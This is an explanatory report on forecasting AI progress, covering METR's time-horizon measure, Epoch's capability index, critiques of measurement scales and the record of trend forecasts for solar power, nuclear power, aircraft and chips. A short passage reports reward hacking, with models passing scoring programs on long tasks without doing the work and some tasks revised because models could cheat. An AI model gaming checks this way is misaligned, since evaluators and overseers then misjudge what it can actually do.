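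A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 data best, so the benchmark showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests AI companies haven't focused on in recent training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit the newer training methods because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have sped up as much.

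The study is good evidence that progress in programming and mathematics accelerated around 2024, but weaker evidence about the 2030s. A curve that predicts well six months ahead may not predict well ten years ahead. The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 had no reason to draw a separate line for reasoning models.

### Whether "exponential" describes AI or the ruler

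An accelerating curve shows that AI is improving faster only if equal distances on the vertical axis stand for equal improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has this property. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. Test scores can rank people or models without measuring how far apart they are.

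The same applies to more sophisticated measures. Epoch AI calculates the ECI by assuming that, as a model gets more capable, its score on every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. This assumption determines the size of an ECI point, and Lewis doubts that it holds for benchmarks as different as chess puzzles and science questions. Time horizons are in minutes, which are real units, but Lewis finds that taking them literally leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, that update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

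Lewis suspects that AI time horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. AI that improves by equal steps in difficulty would then have an exponentially growing time horizon. The results on METR's tasks fit this explanation, as each additional 6% of tasks that a model completes corresponds to roughly one doubling of its horizon. Lewis also thinks the acceleration of 2024 may be partly an artifact, because benchmarks released since then separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, which would make steady progress look faster. WeirdML, a single benchmark without this change, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

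A forecaster can accept much of this and still use the trend, because predicting a date requires only a quantity that changes predictably over time and a threshold on the same scale, not a true scale of capability. If two scales always rank models in the same order, a model that crosses the threshold on one also crosses the matching threshold on the other, so the date is the same. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the METR horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which is also the doubling time Moss estimated from METR's data. The linear trend in the ECI and the exponential trend in METR's horizon are therefore much the same trend.

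Lewis's argument still matters for the choice of curve. People like straight lines because they are simple, but a line that is straight on one scale bends on another unless the two scales are linearly related. Simplicity is therefore a weak reason to prefer a curve, and tests like Epoch AI's are a better one. The argument also weakens claims that progress is slowing, because they require a scale with equal steps, as do claims that it is speeding up.

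Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's scale against the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This supports Lewis's point that equal multiples of the time horizon can differ in difficulty.

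But Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them into human time, and after rescaling, their graph was almost the same as METR's. Each step on their scale multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor on every task, so a step has a definite meaning, at least for these tasks. AI has improved at a fairly steady rate on this scale, and the growth is exponential only when expressed in hours. Nguyen and Fithian saw no reason to assume that the relationship between ability and hours will stay the same for tasks longer than METR's, which go up to about 30 hours. A forecast that extends the trend to a horizon of months or years has to assume that it will.

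### Which graphs people see and what is in them

People mostly see the graphs that others found worth sharing. Suppose 20 groups each track a different measure of AI, all 20 measures are growing steadily, and random variation gives each an independent 10% chance of seeming to speed up. The chance that at least one seems to speed up is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, and that graph is likely to get the most attention. If each also has a 10% chance of seeming to level off, skeptics will probably have a graph to share too.

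Nguyen and Fithian describe how far METR's graph has spread. The *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistor counts on computer chips, and the graph helped inspire calls for slowing AI development. Selection could explain why people noticed this graph in particular, but not the points METR added after publishing it in March 2025, because nobody could have chosen the graph for results that didn't exist yet. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months before publication, and it grew faster than that across the models METR added from then until May 2026.

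Agreement among many graphs is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) guesses that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth about three independent ones. The formula for correlated opinions gives the same answer if each pair of benchmarks has a correlation of about 0.3.

The choice of tasks can also change the shape of a trend. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to progress near that level and to little else. Scores on it can stay near zero for years, shoot up and then level off while the models improve steadily. A rise of 20 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, could mean that models had become much better at mathematics or, as Lizka notes, that they had learned one skill that solved 60 similar problems. METR's results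 have also depended on a few tasks. When Opus 4.5 came out, only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most, according to *How to game the METR plot*, so solving one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

Test designers also leave out whole kinds of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* lists automatic scoring among the ways METR's tasks differ from real ones. A program can more easily check whether code runs than whether a strategy was wise or a client was satisfied. Since AI companies prefer to train models on tasks that a program can check, benchmarks probably overstate how fast AI is improving at work in general. But benchmark designers retire tests that models have mastered and write harder ones, so someone who looks only at current scores may underestimate how far AI has come.

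Farmer and Lafond's data illustrate another kind of selection. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster working when the records began couldn't have known which technologies to drop, and would probably have done worse than the tests on the remaining 53 suggest.

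## How trend forecasts did for other technologies

Researchers have tested trend extrapolation far more thoroughly on the costs of ordinary products, such as transistors, plastics and beer, than on AI. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, covering 10 to 39 years each. They fitted six proposed laws of progress to the data available at past dates, then compared the resulting forecasts with later costs.

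One of the six was Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips. Under its general form, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A third law relates cost to yearly output, and the other three were variants or combinations of these.

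Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind, though it fell slightly further behind over long periods. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A combination of the two laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

Moore's and Wright's laws do about equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls in proportion to e^(−mt) while total production grows in proportion to e^(gt), then

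cost ∝ (total production)^(−m/g),

which is Wright's law. The cost of solar power has fallen by about 10% a year while the energy it provides has grown by 44% a year, which works out to a fall of about 18% per doubling. The two laws give different forecasts only when production stops growing at its old pace. Moore's law then predicts that costs will keep falling as fast as before, and Wright's law predicts that they will fall more slowly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so past data rarely show whether a trend depends on time or on effort. Spending on AI has also grown quickly while its abilities improved, so a graph of AI progress over time can't show what would happen if spending stopped growing.

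Farmer and Lafond tested 6,391 forecasts across 53 technologies, applying Moore's law to only six years of costs for each forecast and predicting up to twenty years ahead. Their error formula, once adjusted, matched how the errors grew as they forecast further ahead, and they found no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted, although few of the records were long enough to test this. Some trends changed abruptly, but not often or severely enough to make the forecasts useless.

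Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. In a typical year, the change in a technology's cost differed from its average by roughly one year of progress, whether the cost was falling by 5% a year or by 40%. Forecasters can therefore predict when a technology will reach a given cost only a little more precisely from a steep trend than from a gentle one.

These results apply only to technologies that were already improving. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Oil, coal and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, because better extraction methods have only made up for the depletion of the easiest deposits. Capturing carbon dioxide hasn't become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use. But among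 the minority of technologies that do improve, the rate of improvement is very consistent.

### Why a line beat the experts on solar power

Way and colleagues also examined 2,905 projections of the cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. They came from nine teams that model the energy system and the economy together, and climate policy relies on models of this kind. On average, the teams projected that costs would fall by 2.6% a year, and none projected as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, costs after ten years would have been 77% of their 2010 level, but they were about 20%. Extending the older trend of roughly 10% a year would have given 35%, still too high but much closer.

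Many models of this type include Wright's law. They calculate the cheapest way to supply energy, and many assume perfect knowledge of future costs, so without restrictions they would project implausibly fast growth in solar power. Modelers prevented this by limiting how fast solar power could spread and by setting "floor costs" below which its price could never fall. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors, and real costs have repeatedly dropped below them. Both restrictions raise the projected cost of solar power, so averaging thousands of projections did not cancel the error.

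The comparison is somewhat unfair to the modelers, who don't intend their projections as forecasts. Their models also do better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels. But a forecast for 2020 published in 2010 and based only on Wright's law was far more accurate than any of the models' projections from that time. Simple trend forecasts can still be too conservative. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgments with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies, in which every method tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

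People who expect AI progress to level off face the same difficulty as the solar modelers. There is probably a ceiling somewhere, but guessing its height can make a forecast worse than ignoring the ceiling would. Ignoring a ceiling can also produce a badly wrong forecast, as the history of aircraft speed shows.

### Trends that broke

The air speed record rose an average of 16 miles per hour a year until the mid-1950s and 129 miles per hour a year from then until 1965, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. Jet and rocket engines made this possible, and the US Air Force paid for much of the work because it wanted faster bombers and fighters. Test pilots first exceeded Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, in 1953 and Mach 3 in 1956. At that pace, they would have reached Mach 8 by 1971.

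Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* explains why this didn't happen. The government stopped buying faster planes, even though engineers had solved many of the technical problems. Shock waves cause a great deal of drag above the speed of sound, but in 1956 two government researchers proposed a design that also used them to help lift the plane. The builders of the SR-71 spy plane used titanium because flying at Mach 3 would make an aluminum plane too hot. But missiles could replace bombers and could also shoot them down, as the Soviet Union showed in 1960 by hitting an American spy plane at the altitude planned for the Mach 3 B-70 bomber. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, decided that slower and cheaper fighters were enough. In 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 against a supersonic airliner, after years of objections to its cost, noise and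 sonic booms.

Fighters now generally stay below Mach 2.5, and ordinary airliners stay below the speed of sound. The speed records showed no sign of this beforehand, since they rose fastest in the trend's last decade. If AI progress has sped up since 2024, that alone doesn't make its trend more likely to last.

Nuclear power grew in the 1970s about as fast as solar and wind power have grown in recent decades, and then leveled off. Its costs rose as it spread, though Wright's law predicts that they would fall. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has generally increased by a factor of two or three, and they note that making power cleaner and safer costs money. For several decades, forecasts of these costs were too low by a factor of about three, which probably encouraged reactor construction. Experts were too optimistic about nuclear power and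 too pessimistic about solar power, and extrapolating past costs would probably have given better forecasts of both.

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, rose as transistors shrank, because smaller transistors switch faster. For a long time, shrinking them also left the heat produced by each square millimeter of chip roughly unchanged. In spring 2002, according to AnandTech, Intel still expected its then-current design to reach 10 GHz. But by 2004 some parts of a transistor were only five or six layers of atoms thick, and current leaked through them even when the transistor was off. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) reports that Intel admitted it had hit a "thermal wall". The company turned to chips with several processors working side by side.

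Forecasters expected desktop chips to run at around 30 GHz by 2010. A chip that Intel announced in June 2014 ran at 4 GHz, only slightly faster than one from 2004, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *a decade at the ceiling*. Yet the newer chip had about 1.4 billion transistors, compared with 125 million in the older one, and could do far more computing. Anyone who measured computing power by clock speed would have concluded that progress had stopped, although engineers were still increasing computing power in other ways.

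### Moore's law as a plan

In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every year and would exceed 65,000 by 1975 (Kogge, *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*). The doubling time later lengthened to about two years, but the trend continued for decades. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and all the counts from the next four years fell within the predicted range.

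Moore's law lasted partly because the chip industry planned by it. The industry published a shared roadmap, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), of what future generations of chips would need and when. Suppliers of machines and materials could prepare for the same dates, and chipmakers had reason to fear falling behind competitors that kept to the schedule. ITRS's *Looking to the Future* attributes the law's survival to a series of replacements. New kinds of transistor replaced old ones, and when simply shrinking transistors stopped working, engineers found other ways to improve them and then began building chips in three dimensions.

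An industry can't keep every trend going by planning for it. Clock speeds stopped rising despite the roadmap, and successive editions of the roadmap pushed back the dates for smaller transistor gates by three years and then by five. Moore's law is a weaker precedent for trends in general than its fame suggests, because companies spent heavily to make the forecast come true. If AI companies budget on the assumption that progress will continue, they will also help it continue, for as long as investors pay and the technical problems have solutions.

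### Sudden jumps

A trend forecast can also fail because a technology jumps far ahead of its past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) searched for such jumps to help judge whether AI might make one. The researchers began with about ninety suggestions, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora. They then looked for measurements and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge length to the temperatures at which superconductors work.

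They measured each leap by how many years of earlier progress it contained. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in the five years after the last measurement, the leap contained 100 years of progress and put the technology 95 years ahead of its trend. They found ten events that were at least a century ahead of a clear earlier trend. Of the 38 trends, 12 included such a leap.

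| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of sending a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |
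| AlexNet image-recognition program, 2012 | Share of images labeled incorrectly | Less than 10 |

The rate of 12 in 38 is an upper bound on how common leaps are, because the researchers chose cases that looked likely to contain one. On average, a trend had one large, clear leap per thousand years, or about a 1% chance per decade, though the records for early centuries are poor. Whether a technology made a leap also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in energy per weight but not clearly a leap in energy per dollar. The ratings of the best chess programs had no leap of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

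### Forecasting a quantity and forecasting a use

Trend extrapolation has a good record at predicting measured quantities, chiefly the costs of technologies as they improve. Nagy and colleagues studied only technologies whose products had kept the same function throughout a record of at least ten years, and AI benchmarks usually saturate much sooner. People who forecast AGI also try to predict when a new use of technology will become possible, and forecasters have a less consistent record at this.

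*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts came from five authors, one of whom had made them in a novel. Ten senior scientists at the US Army judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world as a tested system, a commercial product or an experimental deployment, and could give partial credit. The average score was 76%.

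| Forecasts | Years ahead | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dated technology events, reviewed by Fye and colleagues in 2013 | 1–10 | 38–39% |
| Dated technology events, same review | 11 or more | 14% |
| Computers and communication in 2000, forecast in 1967 and reviewed by Albright in 2002 | 33 | About 80% |
| All other fields, same forecasts | 33 | Below about 50% |
| Military information technology in 2020 | 20–30 | 87% |
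| Weapons, vehicles and protection in 2020 | 20–30 | 65% |

The reviews disagree partly because they scored different things. Fye and colleagues counted a ten-year forecast as correct only if the event happened between seven and thirteen years later. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as correct if it existed by 2020, even if it appeared fifteen years earlier than forecast. Their 76% is therefore better evidence that forecasters can predict whether a technology will arrive than that they can predict when. It also leaves out technologies that arrived without being forecast, and it doesn't show how many of the forecasts were easy.

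Albright thought that the 1967 forecasters did well on computers because they could already see steady trends in cost and performance. This supports using measured trends to forecast AI, since AI depends on the same kind of technology. Based on the poor record of the breakthroughs that MIT's *Technology Review* picked, *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* similarly suggests that people might predict breakthroughs better by watching which technologies are improving rapidly, as computer chips have.

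Even a good trend gives only a rough date for a new use, as Nagy and colleagues' solar forecast shows. From data for 1977 to 2009, they projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Forecasters knew the price solar had to beat, because electricity from coal cost about 5 cents at the power plant. The central forecast falls below that price soon after 2020, but the bottom of the range does so before 2020, and the top is still more than twice coal's price in 2030. The date also depends on what counts as competing with coal, because large solar plants produce electricity for about two-thirds of the cost of home systems, and none of these figures include storage for when the sun isn't shining.

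## The time-horizon trend

Forecasters of solar power had decades of price data, but most measures of AI become too easy for new models within a few years. That is one reason many forecasts of AGI use METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Nathan Witkin notes in a critical article for Transformer. The series starts in 2019 with GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds, and now includes models that can finish tasks that take a person a week.

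### From tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 97 come from METR's HCAST collection, seven are the research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench, and 66 are very short new tasks for testing older models.

| Task | Time a skilled person needs |
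|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Work out the rules for converting one data format into another and write a program that does it | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

Kwa and colleagues then timed skilled people on the tasks. Most were professionals with about five years of experience, who earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. The researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the average. They had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

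Next, each model tried each task about eight times, using tools that let it write and run programs. A program scored the attempts, and METR counted an attempt as a success if it reached a level set from human performance. It then fitted an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes people a time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p = 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β).

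Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so β is about 1, and the curve gives the model about a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task. METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often misread the horizon as the length of time an AI can work on its own. Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always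 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The seven-month doubling and its arithmetic

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249). A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, added OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes, and put the doubling time at 207 days. The 80% horizon had grown at nearly the same rate.

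The older GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 sampled failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. Half of o1's sampled failures came from giving up too early, though o1 was failing on harder tasks than GPT-4.

The time T that a horizon takes to grow from h to H depends on the doubling time d:

T = d × log₂(H/h)

METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so going from a one-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes log₂ 167, or 7.4, doublings. That takes 52 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 30 months if it doubles every four. The four-month pace matters because the newest models in the March 2025 paper were already above the long-run trend line. The table starts both projections from a one-hour horizon in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

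| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon reaches 167 hours | June 2029 | August 2027 |
| Horizon in November 2026 | 8 hours | 38 hours |
| Horizon at the end of 2029 | 310 hours, about two working months | 23,000 hours, more than eleven working years |

METR projected that AI systems would reach a 167-hour time horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Kwa and colleagues called this extrapolation naive because the growth rate might change and the tasks might not represent real work.

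An error in the measured horizons affects a long forecast less than an error in the doubling time. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the trend would have the same slope, and each forecast date would be 3.3 doublings later, which is 23 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one. But choosing the wrong one of these two paces would make the forecast horizon for the end of 2029 wrong by a factor of about 74.

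### The revision and the measurements of 2026

In January 2026 METR released a new version of the test with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR measured 14 models again, and the recent trend became steeper.

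| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (original results for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR said that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes. A change of about a fifth in the doubling time is large for a forecast, because it shifts the projected time to go from one hour to 167 hours by about eight months. But the new estimate was inside the old interval, and both versions showed faster growth since 2023 than the long-run trend.

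The table gives the horizons of some leading models since 2023. The first four rows are from the January revision. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, so its current figures for these models may differ slightly.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
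| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | About 16 hours | METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable |
| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | About a work week | Measured with longer tasks |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over that year, a seven-month doubling time would have raised the horizon from one hour to 3.3 hours, and a four-month doubling time would have raised it to eight. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, above both projections, and the bottom of its wide interval was above the seven-month projection. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's later fit for models since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

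METR published the latest figures on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to The Information's account of the report, relayed in Faisal's (2026) *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the four-month line drawn from early 2025 was almost exactly right, and the seven-month line was too low by a factor of five. METR had changed its tasks, which could explain some of the difference, but the January revision also changed the tasks and didn't move any horizon by nearly that much.

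Getting from a 40-hour horizon to a month-long one of 167 hours takes 2.1 more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a month around July 2027. Even if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, the horizon would reach a month in early 2028, before the earliest date in METR's 2025 projection.

### Why the tasks run out at the top

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and harder ones that it usually fails. The journalist Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that could show the limit of its abilities. The interval for its time horizon, 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR's David Rein wrote of the result, "When we say the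 measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

METR also revised the estimate after publication. Aigazine reported the original figure as 14.5 hours, with an interval from six hours to nearly 98. The March correction reduced it to 12 hours, so the original was about 20% higher than METR's current estimate.

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing a month-long task takes someone a month, and a reliable average requires several people to try it. In the original study, only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, METR had measured human times for just five and estimated the rest.

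Long tasks also give models more chances to pass the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the recorded successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. Counting those runs as successes would overstate the most capable models' time horizons.

When Claude Mythos Preview appeared on the time-horizon graph in May 2026, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that it had "broken" the graph. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at 50% success, and that the same tasks left plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, two doublings below its 50% horizon. If each doubling takes four months,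 switching to the 80% horizon would keep the test usable for only eight more months.

METR has responded mainly by adding harder tasks. When it doubled the number of long tasks in January, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November set includes tasks much longer than any in the original set and some that are more open-ended.

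In July METR also proposed a measure that doesn't depend on passing or failing tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI and a human researcher would produce the same improvement. The AI is the better value only below that budget. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best of them made the training only about 1.5% faster.

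Such a measure isn't limited by the difficulty of its hardest task, but so far it covers only one project. Its results were also much less impressive than the time horizons from the same period, which suggests that long software tasks and original improvements to a highly optimized program test different abilities.

### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin argues in Transformer that METR's graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Besides automatic scoring, Witkin cites other differences that METR itself listed between its tasks and real ones. The tasks don't involve coordinating or competing with anyone, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and few have a penalty for mistakes.

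Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra kind lowered the models' success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for the task's length. But models improved about equally fast on the messier and the cleaner tasks. Among tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups.

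If that held for all work, messiness would lower the trend line without flattening it, and AI would be able to do messy work a fixed time after it could do clean work. But the evidence covers only a narrow range of messiness, because METR's messiest task was less messy than an ordinary research paper.

The November 2026 report included tasks that need judgment, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its researchers didn't consider any of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for skepticism about AI hype, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. The results show a gap between models and people on these tasks, but METR can't measure how fast it is closing until it has tested several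 generations of models in the same way.

Naam, a technology writer, compared the graph with records of real work. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google published how often their AI succeeded on tasks of different lengths inside the companies. By Naam's calculation, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations based on METR's measurements gave task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

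Part of that gap exists because METR timed contractors who were new to each task. On a handful of real problems from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the usual maintainers. If OpenAI's times describe people who already know the work, correcting for that difference alone leaves a gap of about two to seven times.

A constant 33-fold gap would equal about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because the length of tasks AI handled inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than on METR's trend line. This is the best evidence so far that the trend doesn't carry over to real work, but it covers only a few months at one company. OpenAI's researchers also choose what to give the AI, and if they give it harder problems as it improves, its success rate at each task length will rise more slowly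 than its abilities.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the quality of METR's tasks but call the graph's premise flawed, because it ranks each task by how long a person takes. One of the tasks, writing a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, takes experts about 23 and a half hours. People and AI find different things hard, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes. AI fails at some simple spatial reasoning but quickly does some work that would take a person an extremely long time.

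For METR's tasks, the time people need is still a good predictor of how often models succeed. The logarithm of that time had a correlation of 0.91 with the models' average success rate, higher than the typical correlation of 0.73 between two models' results. The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is an exception. Tasks that a computer can check and that people solve by writing programs are more alike than human work in general, so the correlation could be much weaker for other kinds of work.

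The times are also uncertain. Witkin criticizes METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of people. METR's method treats the average time of the successful attempts as exact, even if there were only one or two, and ignores the failures. In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the calculation with these uncertainties included.

| What ErnestScribbler tested | Effect |
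|---|---|
| Uncertainty about human times | Intervals for the horizons 14% wider |
| Failed human attempts included | Horizons 28–47% longer |
| All times wrong by the typical difference between two people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Any of these variations | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

An error that multiplies every task time by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, which is why the doubling time hardly changed. The reanalysis therefore answers most of Witkin's objection as it applies to the trend, but not as it applies to any single horizon. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible error that would affect the slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for an average professional, and the real trend would be steeper than the graph shows.

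### Few models, and training aimed at the test

The original line was fitted to 13 leading models, and an early version of the analysis used less data. Using only models from 2023 and 2024, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about six months, and using only 2024 models, about three. They judged neither a sound basis for a forecast, so they wrote the 66 very short tasks to include models back to 2019. This extended the line but put more weight on models that could do little more than complete a sentence. The January 2026 revision still had only 11 record-setting models.

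The horizon estimates also share errors. If METR happens to choose tasks that suit AI, every model's estimated horizon will be too long. METR is therefore more confident in the slope than in any one horizon. This reasoning holds as long as the shared error stays the same from older to newer models, but the few long tasks affect the newest models' estimates far more than those of older models. The evidence for acceleration comes from the newest models, so it rests on the least certain estimates.

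METR's tasks also suit reinforcement learning, or training by reward, so the time horizon could grow faster than AI's ability to do other things. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that companies can't train on them, but companies can still train on similar ones.

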